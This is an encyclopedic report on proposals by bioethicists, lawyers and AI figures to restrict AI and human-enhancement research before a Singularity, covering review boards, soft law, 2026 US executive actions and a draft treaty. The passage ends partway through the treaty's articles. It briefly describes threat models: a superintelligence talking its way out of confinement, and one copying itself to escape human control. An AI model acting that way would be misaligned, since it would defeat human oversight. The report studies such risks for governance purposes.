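# Bioethicists' calls to limit enhancement and AI research before the Singularity

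## What the Singularity means and why bioethicists took it up

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. Since about 2000, a number of bioethicists, doctors, lawyers and technologists have argued that the law should limit some kinds of research before then. They want early limits, meaning rules that legislators or professional bodies adopt before the capability in question exists. Bioethicists study and advise on the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. Many became interested in the Singularity through human enhancement, the use of drugs, genes or devices to raise human capacities beyond what health requires, and some have since applied the same arguments to artificial intelligence (AI).

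### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The idea rests on a short argument by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

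Machine ability would grow without limit if each round of design added at least as much as the one before, but it would level off if each round added only half as much. For example, a machine that improves by ten points, then five, then two and a half will never gain more than twenty in all. Improvements might well get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the argument alone does not establish which pattern holds.

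Good's conclusions fit neither side of the later dispute very well. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" of this kind might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good (1962) suggested that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. Yet the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did.

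Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known statement of the idea in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. By "singularity" he meant a point past which existing models of the world no longer work, because something more intelligent than people is driving events. He listed four ways it might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might do so together, people might join themselves to computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building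 a mind from nothing, so enhancement was part of his idea of the Singularity from the start.

The word was in use at least ten years before the 1993 essay, which popular accounts often credit with its first use. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives as its earliest citation a piece by Vinge in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and Vinge later recalled using the term on a panel in 1982. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) had used it earlier in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, where he recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and the appearance of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word could be his or von Neumann's. The conversation was about technical progress in general and, as Vinge pointed out, not about machines cleverer than people, a meaning that Vinge added.

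Vinge also gave an early argument against the proposals that this report covers. He wrote that automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it, progress would continue. He doubted that safeguards would work either, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and a machine with strict safety rules would lose out to less restricted competitors. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

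### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

People often use three other terms in place of "the Singularity", and a law would cover different machines depending on which of the three it used.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make this measurable. They took a well-educated adult as the standard and split human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They score each ability with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, and count a system that reaches 100% as AGI. They deliberately left out physical skills and economic value. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not meaningfully general, so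 matching it cannot be what "general" means. That seems a fair complaint about the word, but it matters less to someone drafting a rule, who needs a standard inspectors can apply more than a philosophically tidy one.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Good's argument is about how AGI would lead to superintelligence, and how quickly. Vinge distinguished two versions of superintelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind that runs very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind from a human one. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

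Transformative AI is a matter of effects. It is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is superintelligent. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-making of the Open Philanthropy Project and offered more detailed tests, any one of which would do:

- AI could perform every function of human scientists in developing a technology that then brings about such a transition.
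- At roughly the cost of human labour, AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

A surveillance system could meet the last of these while being unable to hold a conversation, and a ban on superintelligence would not cover it. But nobody can be sure that a technology is transformative until the change has happened, and people disagree about how much change counts. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* describes some writers using the term for changes on the scale of electricity and others reserving it for changes on the scale of the agricultural revolution.

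### What bioethics had to offer

The word "bioethics" dates from 1927, but the field took shape around 1970, in two versions. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, traces one to Van Rensselaer Potter, an American biochemist who wanted a "science of survival" that would join biology, ecology and ethics. The other grew up at Georgetown University and dealt mostly with clinical practice and research. Human extinction would have been an ordinary topic for Potter's version, but the Georgetown version became part of the daily work of hospitals and universities, and its practitioners are experienced mainly with procedures.

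The best known of these is the institutional review board. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had withheld treatment for forty years from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama. Two years later Congress required institutions seeking federal money for research on people to set up review boards. It also created a national commission, which included some of the first bioethicists, to write principles for such research. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It must approve a study before the work begins, a requirement called prior review. The board considers whether the risks to the subjects are reasonable given the expected benefits and whether the subjects will understand what they are agreeing to. It can demand changes, refuse permission, or stop a study that is under way.

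The American rules tell review boards not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. The boards exist to protect the people in the experiment. A board that considered what a line of research might do to humanity in thirty years, as concerns about the Singularity would require, would be a different kind of body.

Institutional biosafety committees come closer. They review work with engineered genes and dangerous microbes and decide what level of containment a laboratory needs to protect its workers and the public. In the United States, they must include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Bioethicists deserve only part of the credit, since the committees grew out of a moratorium that molecular biologists themselves called in 1974 and the Asilomar conference that followed. A moratorium is a halt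 meant to end at a date or when stated conditions are met.

Drug approval is older than bioethics. Since 1938, companies in the United States have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Advocates of early limits often want the same requirements for AI or genetic enhancement.

Many of these proposals rest on the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious threat may justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a mild form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective environmental protection. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, who must show that what they propose is safe.

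### Why enhancement and AI arrived together

In 1998 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines and looked forward to it. Joy came away alarmed and wrote a long article, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Much of the later debate follows its outline.

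In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem because each might produce things that, unlike a bomb, can multiply, such as engineered viruses or self-copying robots. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large, secret facilities, but the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy rejected defensive shields as either unachievable in time or as dangerous as the threat. Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

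Joy modeled his proposal on the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons extended. He recognized that a ban would be harder to verify in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because inspectors must be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and these fields do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, even though it would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic one and be willing to blow the whistle.

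Joy wrote less about enhancement in the article than its reputation suggests. He warned that people who re-engineered themselves into "separate and unequal species" would undermine the equality on which democracy rests, but his chief fear about genetics was an artificial plague. He thought that molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He also expected computers powerful enough to support human-level machines by about 2030, a forecast that now looks much less fanciful.

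When Joy raised his worries, acquaintances told him that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day, but this did not reassure him. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer, which is roughly what bioethics already supplied.

Transhumanism, a movement that aims to create a "posthuman" successor to present humanity through genetic and technological enhancement, provided another link. Kellis recounts that the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bioethicists were already arguing with transhumanists about enhancement, so they probably encountered the question of AI through many of the same people. Some of their suspicion of transhumanism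 carried over to the existential-risk movement. Kellis thinks that parts of that movement perpetuate inequality and eugenic practices, and wants health professionals to oppose those parts while taking threats to humanity seriously.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, the historian Bess (2016) recommended postponing both radical self-modification and human-level AI until society had had time to gauge the consequences. Earlier shifts, such as the one from stone tools to metal, took centuries, and people adjusted their values and habits along the way. Bess expected the coming shift to take four or five decades, or a century at most. A scientist had told him that it was too early to worry about the Singularity, comparing it to warning a cave man at his campfire about global warming.

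### Where AI stands in December 2026

That comparison has not lasted well. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have found proofs of major open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, which is the loop Good described, except that people are still involved. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the Singularity was already under way, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman was describing a smooth curve with no decisive tipping point, so his Singularity is milder than Vinge's. On Vinge's forecast, "before it arrives" means before 2030, but on Clark's account that time has already passed.

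The proposals differ in how much they would stop. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno wants AI research to be reviewed before it begins. Others have called for a treaty against altering the human species, limits on enhancing human intelligence, or a halt to AI that improves itself. Some opponents think the research should continue, while others would rather address the harms existing technology is causing. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write rules for a capability that does not yet exist, and whether those rules would still work once it does.

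## Review of AI research before it is done

Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, made perhaps the most direct case for reviewing AI research before it is done. In *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, Moreno (2019) compared two ways researchers might create a new kind of intelligence and pointed out that regulators were watching only the less likely one. The essay first appeared in The Regulatory Review, a publication of the university's law school, in a series on the future of American health care.

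### The gap between biology and engineering

Putting human neurons into a monkey embryo might accidentally produce an unusually intelligent animal, and scientists who do it have to comply with a great deal of regulation. In 2019, engineers whose work might lead to the Singularity did not have to comply with any, which Moreno called a regulatory gap.

Moreno thought the animal experiments were far less likely to succeed, even if nobody supervised them. An animal's skull is the wrong shape for a human brain, and adding human neural cells to mice may not make them any smarter. Changing certain genes helps mice run mazes, but they remain within the normal range for mice. Meanwhile, thousands of engineers were improving AI almost daily, and many experts expected human-like machine intelligence within decades. Moreno did not claim to know that this would end badly, but he thought it foolish to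 ignore the risk. He also thought that even one harmless machine of this kind would challenge the way people see their place in creation.

Moreno's last premise was that once a machine reached human intelligence, it would write software that no person could write and so immediately overtake its makers. He wrote that by then "a recall may be beside the point".

He therefore suggested industry standards modelled on the review before clinical trials of new drugs. Companies would have to assess the implications of their work before taking critical steps. He also asked whether an agency like the US Consumer Product Safety Commission should have the power to check that they did.

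Moreno's proposal is milder than the comparison with drugs implies. An American drug company must send its plan for a trial to the Food and Drug Administration, and may begin after thirty days unless the agency objects. In Moreno's version, the company would assess its own project, and the regulator would only verify that the company had applied the standards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is also an odd choice because it does not approve products before they go on sale. Its best-known power is the recall, which Moreno expected to come too late.

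Several of Moreno's facts are out of date. He wrote that no AI could modify its own software. Seven years later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Moreno also described self-driving cars that could handle little more than a featureless interstate, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic.

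Moreno also reported that fewer and fewer computer scientists expected human-like intelligence to come from the "brute force" of memory capacity. Scale turned out to matter a great deal, though more in computing power and training data than in storage. Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers train them with more computing power. Moreno was right that machine learning was the promising route, but it depended on the kind of scale he had played down.

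AI engineering is also now partly regulated. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*.

Most of these changes strengthen Moreno's case, since the engineering route now looks far more likely than it did in 2019. The premise that machines would overtake their makers at once has held up less well. People still direct AI development, and progress has come in a series of new models. If it continues that way, people could intervene between models, and a recall may sometimes work. A recall would not work for a model that the public can download, because nobody can retrieve all the copies.

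### Sorting projects by risk

Moreno did not say in any detail what reviewers should look for. Six years earlier, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed an answer in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that research into AGI is unethical unless careful safety design comes first. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of superhuman AI.

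Yampolskiy and Fox started from restrictions that already exist. The law limits experiments on people and animals to protect the subjects, and moratoriums cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to protect everyone. They thought that AGI research could be objectionable on both grounds. A machine that could solve any kind of problem and improve itself might outcompete people for the resources they need to live. If its design were close enough to a human mind, it might also feel pain, and many experiments on it would then be wrong for the same reason that cruel experiments on people are.

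Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a board like those that review medical research. AI experts trained in the ethical questions would decide whether each proposed project was narrow AI, meaning a system for one specific domain, or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects could go ahead. For the rest, the board could require supervision, limit funding, or impose a partial or complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox were encouraged that medical boards had regulated research practice despite much criticism and little formal power, and that biologists had adhered to the Asilomar guidelines.

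The argument about suffering fits existing review boards quite well, because they exist to protect the subjects of experiments. The argument about extinction requires a board to consider everyone outside the laboratory, which American medical boards are not supposed to do. Sorting projects into narrow and general AI has also become less reliable, because a project with a modest-sounding goal can produce a general system. Yampolskiy and Fox gave spellchecking as an example of narrow work, but today's language models correct spelling as a by-product of learning to predict text of every kind.

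Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) that people kept calling for boards to review AI research without saying how to set one up. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, published her design. She found that by September 2019, 11,913 boards for research on people had registered with the American authorities, compared with 1,362 biosafety committees. Jordan nevertheless took the biosafety committee as her main model, because it handles the research whose hazards are least certain.

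Biosafety committees work with four risk groups. The more harm a microbe or toxin could do, and the fewer the means of preventing or treating that harm, the higher its group and the closer the scrutiny. Jordan drew up similar groups for AI:

| Risk group | Possible effect on people or animals | Jordan's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to decision-making or welfare | A game that predicts how players will perform and adjusts to them |
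| 2 | Limited interference, unless someone takes preventive or corrective steps in time | Autocorrect, or diagnostic software that leaves doctors worse at diagnosis without it |
| 3 | Significant interference, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | A machine that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film *A.I.* |
| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A superintelligence that copies itself and escapes human control |

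Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people. They would need expertise in designing and programming AI, and at least one would come from outside the institution. One member would speak "for" AI as its capabilities grew, much as vets speak for the animals on animal research committees. Researchers would submit a form describing the system they planned to produce, its expected risks and benefits, its connection to any network, any possible military use, and the researchers' ties to industry.

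The level of review would depend on the project. A class that took an existing system apart to see how it worked would only have to notify the committee, while a laboratory testing a new learning algorithm in group 2 would need approval before starting. The committee would pass the most worrying projects in groups 3 and 4 to a federal body. Jordan modelled this body on a committee at the National Institutes of Health that held public hearings on the riskiest genetic experiments until 2019.

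Jordan wanted the committees to answer narrow questions about the harm a particular project might do. They would not judge the value of AI as a whole, or oversee basic research with only a hypothetical connection to AI. That keeps the job manageable, but a committee that reviews projects one at a time may never consider their combined effects.

She also acknowledged that some existing boards have become rigid and bureaucratic and have taken up a good deal of researchers' time and money, and that powerful interests have captured others. Where boards lacked resources, enforcement powers or a fair system of appeals, some investigators deliberately ignored them.

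### Rules without a statute

Jordan's federal committee would need an act of Congress. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a report from a project at the Hastings Center, Wallach, Gomes and colleagues wanted binding law only where other solutions were insufficient, and called for an international congress on governing AI. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute where Moreno is a fellow, had held three workshops for the project from the autumn of 2015, each with 20 to 25 AI developers, lawyers, philosophers and other experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid for the workshops.

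The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote the report's case for "soft law", which includes professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and anything else that sets expectations a government cannot directly enforce. Marchant doubted that ordinary regulation could work for AI. The technology spans industries and agencies, and no existing agency is responsible for, say, the risk of extinction from superintelligence. AI also develops faster than regulators can write rules, which Marchant calls the pacing problem, and competing governments are reluctant to restrict their own companies. A professional body can adopt a code fairly quickly, revise it when the facts change and apply it across borders.

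Marchant called this a second-best solution for three reasons. Only the "good guys" comply, companies can use a code to appear to be dealing with a problem when they are not, and the language is often too vague for anyone to tell whether they have kept to it.

He and Wendell Wallach, the ethicist who edited the report, therefore looked for institutions that could enforce soft law indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, already acts against companies that break their public promises on privacy, and could do the same when they break promises about AI. A court could treat a widely accepted standard as the measure of reasonable care. Insurers could make compliance a condition of coverage, as some already did for companies working with nanotechnology. Journals and funders could refuse work that broke the code.

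Wallach and Marchant also wanted companies to set up technology review boards that would cover more than research ethics. They had noticed that existing boards often do not review AI work because nobody outside the laboratory takes part in it. Engineers may develop a robot to care for elderly people without involving any elderly people, and a model trained on an existing database affects no one until its release. The new boards would think through worst cases, plan for disasters and work out who would be responsible if a system failed. An ethics officer would take the boards' concerns to the company's directors, because reports from review boards are easy to lose or ignore.

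Some of these enforcement methods look weak against the companies that matter most to the Singularity. Journals and grant-makers have little power over a company that raises billions from investors and publishes only what it chooses. The Federal Trade Commission has more power, but it can only hold a company to its promises, and the company can respond by promising less.

Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly suited response. The European Union had a binding law within about six years. His forecast was more accurate for the United States, where there was also, in a way, a drastic response.

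### A training run before the board

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model larger than any before it and must submit the plan to a committee of the kind Jordan designed.

American review boards have power over universities because universities want federal research money, and over drug companies because those companies need permission to sell their drugs. An AI company with private investors needs neither, so Congress would have to pass a law that says who must apply for review. The law would also have to specify an observable fact that triggers the requirement. Planned computing power is an obvious candidate because a company knows it in advance, but a more efficient method might produce the same abilities with much less of it.

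When the company applies, it can say where the training will happen, how long it will take and how it will protect the model from theft, but it cannot say with much confidence what the model will be able to do. Engineers can use small models to forecast roughly how well a large one will predict text, but they are worse at forecasting which skills it will have. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos identified thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A committee considering the plan to train that model could not have tested it for this ability, because the model did not yet exist.

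Next, the committee has to classify the project. Yampolskiy and Fox's test is easy to apply but not very useful. Any training run at the frontier might lead to AGI, so every such project needs restriction, and the committee still has to choose between light supervision and a ban. Jordan's groups are more detailed, but they classify systems by their effects on people, and a general model has many different effects. The same model might correct one person's spelling (group 2), become another's closest companion (group 3), and, with enough further development, reach group 4. A cautious committee would assume the worst and refer the project to Washington. Other committees would probably do the same, and Jordan worried that a single national body might have more projects than it could handle.

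The committee also needs people who understand the plan. Most people who know how to train frontier models work for the few companies that do it. If the company staffs its own committee, the members will be judging their employer's most expensive project. Universities have a milder form of this conflict of interest. Members from a rival company will have a motive to refuse approval and will learn the secrets of the company under review. Jordan thought the secrecy problem could be solved, since drug companies already list their trials on public registries. But drug companies usually have patents to protect them, while an AI company often has only its head start. Competitors could learn a good deal from a registry entry giving the date and size of a training run.

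If the committee approves a plan, it must still decide which later work the approval covers. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, researchers may not change a study plan without the committee's consent. AI developers change their plans often. After the main training run, they train a model further to follow instructions, reason at length or use other software, and later they may set many copies to work together. Any of these steps could add a dangerous ability. Reviewing each step as a separate project would require the committee to meet constantly, but if it reviewed only the main run, much of the risk would arise after approval. Jordan would also exempt people who buy a commercial system to study it, so a researcher who bought a model and found a way to make it far more capable might never have to apply.

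Staged review, as used in drug trials, could partly solve this problem. A company gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers and reviews the results before giving it to thousands. A committee could likewise approve a training run up to a certain amount of computing, have outsiders test the unfinished model, and then decide whether the company may continue. The committee would have some evidence, but it would still know nothing about abilities that appear only later in training.

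Review takes time, which companies at the frontier are reluctant to lose. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that had to wait for a committee while its rivals did not would have a strong reason to move the work abroad or describe it as something else. A law covering every company in the country would remove the unfairness between them, but companies elsewhere would still have an advantage.

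### Review before release

In June 2026 the United States adopted a form of review that avoids several of these difficulties because it happens after a model is built. President Trump signed an executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. An early draft had allowed up to 90 days, and TAG24 reports that the companies had wanted 14.

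The trigger is a classified set of tests of a model's ability to hack into computer systems. The National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who had lobbied against the earlier draft, understood the order to apply only to a marked jump in hacking ability. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he did not think it covered each new version of an existing model. Officials will use a test that the public cannot see to decide whether a new version counts as a separate project.

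These officials have an easier task than the committee in the example, because they examine a finished model and come from agencies that know a lot about hacking. But they look for only one kind of danger, and only after the model exists. A company could use a new model for months to design its successor before releasing anything, and nobody would review that work under the order. Moreno wanted an assessment before the critical step, which is probably not release for a machine that might improve itself.

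The scheme did not stay voluntary for long. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials approved a general release in July.

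In August the administration finished the detailed framework that the order called for but declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although the order expressly says that it creates no licence. He reasoned that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will not feel free to refuse a request. When Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it.

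Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objected that one administration can decide such things in secret, without a law from Congress. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time over its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", which made its motives hard to judge. Before the export controls, Heath (2026) had criticised the order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Conner wanted Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

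The episode is relevant to Moreno's doubts about recalls, since the government in effect recalled both models. It could do this because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled and because the company obeyed.

### Review before training

The plan closest to Moreno's came from the industry itself. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

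- Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Outsiders would test models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before anyone used it to help build a better one.
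- If a model's abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up, the government could stop its training or use.

Amodei rejected a general pause. He thought it was unworkable, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are so large.

The plan deals with several of the problems in the example. A statute would specify who has to apply. Evaluators inside a company could watch a project change from week to week, which a committee reading forms cannot do, and they would gain some of the expertise that outsiders lack. The waiting period would apply at the point where Moreno feared that people would lose control. But officials would still have to decide which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards are adequate, and the evaluators would need independence from the people they worked with every day.

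Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It is testing a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises why Amodei also wants a law, which is that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is Marchant's point about the "bad guys". Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier, it is a strong argument against relying on soft law there.

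The November plan is open to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms gain control of the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Sacks had been making this charge against Anthropic since 2025, and in August 2026 he made it against an earlier idea for a body that would test models before their release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called that body "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He warned that the FDA takes years to approve a product and that China would win if AI companies had to wait in a similar queue.

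Most of those years go into running the trials. The FDA's initial review of a trial plan, the part Moreno wanted to copy, takes thirty days. Competition from China is a more serious difficulty. Freedom Bunker gives Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would be half of a six-month lead, although the company could continue other work in the meantime. Amodei would tighten controls on chip exports to China to give American companies more time for caution, so his plan depends on those controls working too.

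The charge of capture is partly about motive, which outsiders cannot check. The likely effects are easier to judge. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but rules confined to frontier models would cover only a few companies, all of them rich. A start-up that trained smaller models would be unaffected until it began to catch up. The rules might well protect the leaders then, because a speed limit tends to keep companies in their existing order. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so its willingness to accept the limit is only weak evidence that the limit is in the public interest.

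Other critics think the plan does too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar responded that the law must ban AI too powerful for people to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do this.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the plan assumes competent and moderately cautious companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If that is right, a reviewer could follow every procedure and still approve a project that ends in disaster, because nobody yet knows what a safe application would look like.

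Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about keeping AI under control and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. In June, a government that had just disclaimed any licensing power took two models off the market within a fortnight, which gives his worry some weight. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to come with published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts, which would partly address the problem.

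## A treaty against altering the human species

A group of health lawyers wanted to ban one kind of enhancement outright, rather than let it eventually go ahead after review boards and waiting periods. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted an international treaty that would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo. George Annas and Rosario Isasi worked on health law at Boston University, and Lori Andrews taught law in Chicago. They revised the wording after a September 2001 conference in Boston that ended with a round table on the text.

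Vinge listed biological improvement of the human intellect as one of four routes to the Singularity. The treaty would block part of that route by banning reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing, which changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Drugs, brain implants and computers would remain legal, as would choosing among unaltered embryos.

The three lawyers proposed this limit before anyone had produced a cloned or modified child. The view behind it was fairly conventional. *The Right to Design Babies?* (Andorno and Yamin, 2019) reports that by the end of the 1990s most bioethicists, governments and international organisations had agreed that making inheritable changes to the human genome would be wrong. A European convention of 1997 already forbade such changes. The lawyers wanted a ban that applied everywhere and carried criminal penalties,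 and they defended it on behalf of the whole species.

### The case for a ban

In 2002, safety alone was enough reason not to clone humans. Only 3 to 5 per cent of attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy, and about a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. But Annas and colleagues wanted an argument that would still hold if the technique improved.

Annas and colleagues started from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its central idea, as they read it, is that all people are fundamentally the same and therefore have the same dignity and rights. Slavery and genocide are crimes against humanity because they concern the entire species as well as the victims. Annas and colleagues thought cloning and heritable modification could also be crimes against humanity, because they "can alter the essence of humanity itself" and so threaten the foundation of everyone's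 rights.

The proposed treaty covers cloning, even though a clone is only a copy of an existing person, because the lawyers expected that people who could clone a child would soon try to improve the copy. If they succeeded, a new species or subspecies might emerge, much as the biologist Lee Silver had predicted when he described a future divided between the "GenRich" and the "naturals". The new people might regard the old ones as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter, and the old ones might foresee this and attack first. Because of this danger, which they called "genetic genocide", Annas and colleagues described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

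The danger would shrink if everyone received the same improvements. The lawyers dismissed that prospect as "pie in the sky" when fewer than a tenth of people had access to modern medical care.

Annas and colleagues also argued that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humanity, any more than to design a new lethal virus. This argument does not depend on predicting a massacre. Because the decision affects everyone, they thought a body representing everyone should make it, and that the United Nations was the only candidate. They could imagine circumstances in which it should approve. For example, cloning might save the species if a catastrophe left everyone sterile.

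The treaty's drafters also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. In most countries a fertility clinic may do whatever the law does not forbid, so critics of a new technique have to show that it is harmful. Annas complained in 1998, and again in *Genome Editing 2020* (Annas, 2020), that the ethics committee of American fertility doctors worked on the same assumption. The drafters quoted a strict form of the precautionary principle and argued that the only way to apply it was to outlaw potentially lethal activities, so that their proponents would have to get the law changed before starting.

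That is a heavier burden than drug companies face. A company with a new drug has to meet an agency's published requirements, whereas a clinic that wanted to modify embryos would have to persuade legislators and, under a treaty, other governments. The ban had to be international because researchers can move to another country. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he replied that he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project in Japan.

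### What the convention would forbid

The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species has a preamble and six short articles:

- **Article 1** requires countries to prohibit anyone from starting, or trying to start, a pregnancy with embryos, eggs or sperm that have undergone intentional inheritable modification. It also covers any "other form of gestation", so an artificial womb would not be a way round it.
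- **Article 2** does the same for cloning.
- **Article 3** requires national oversight of fertility clinics and of laboratories that use human eggs, sperm or embryos, with standards for consent, safety and ethics.
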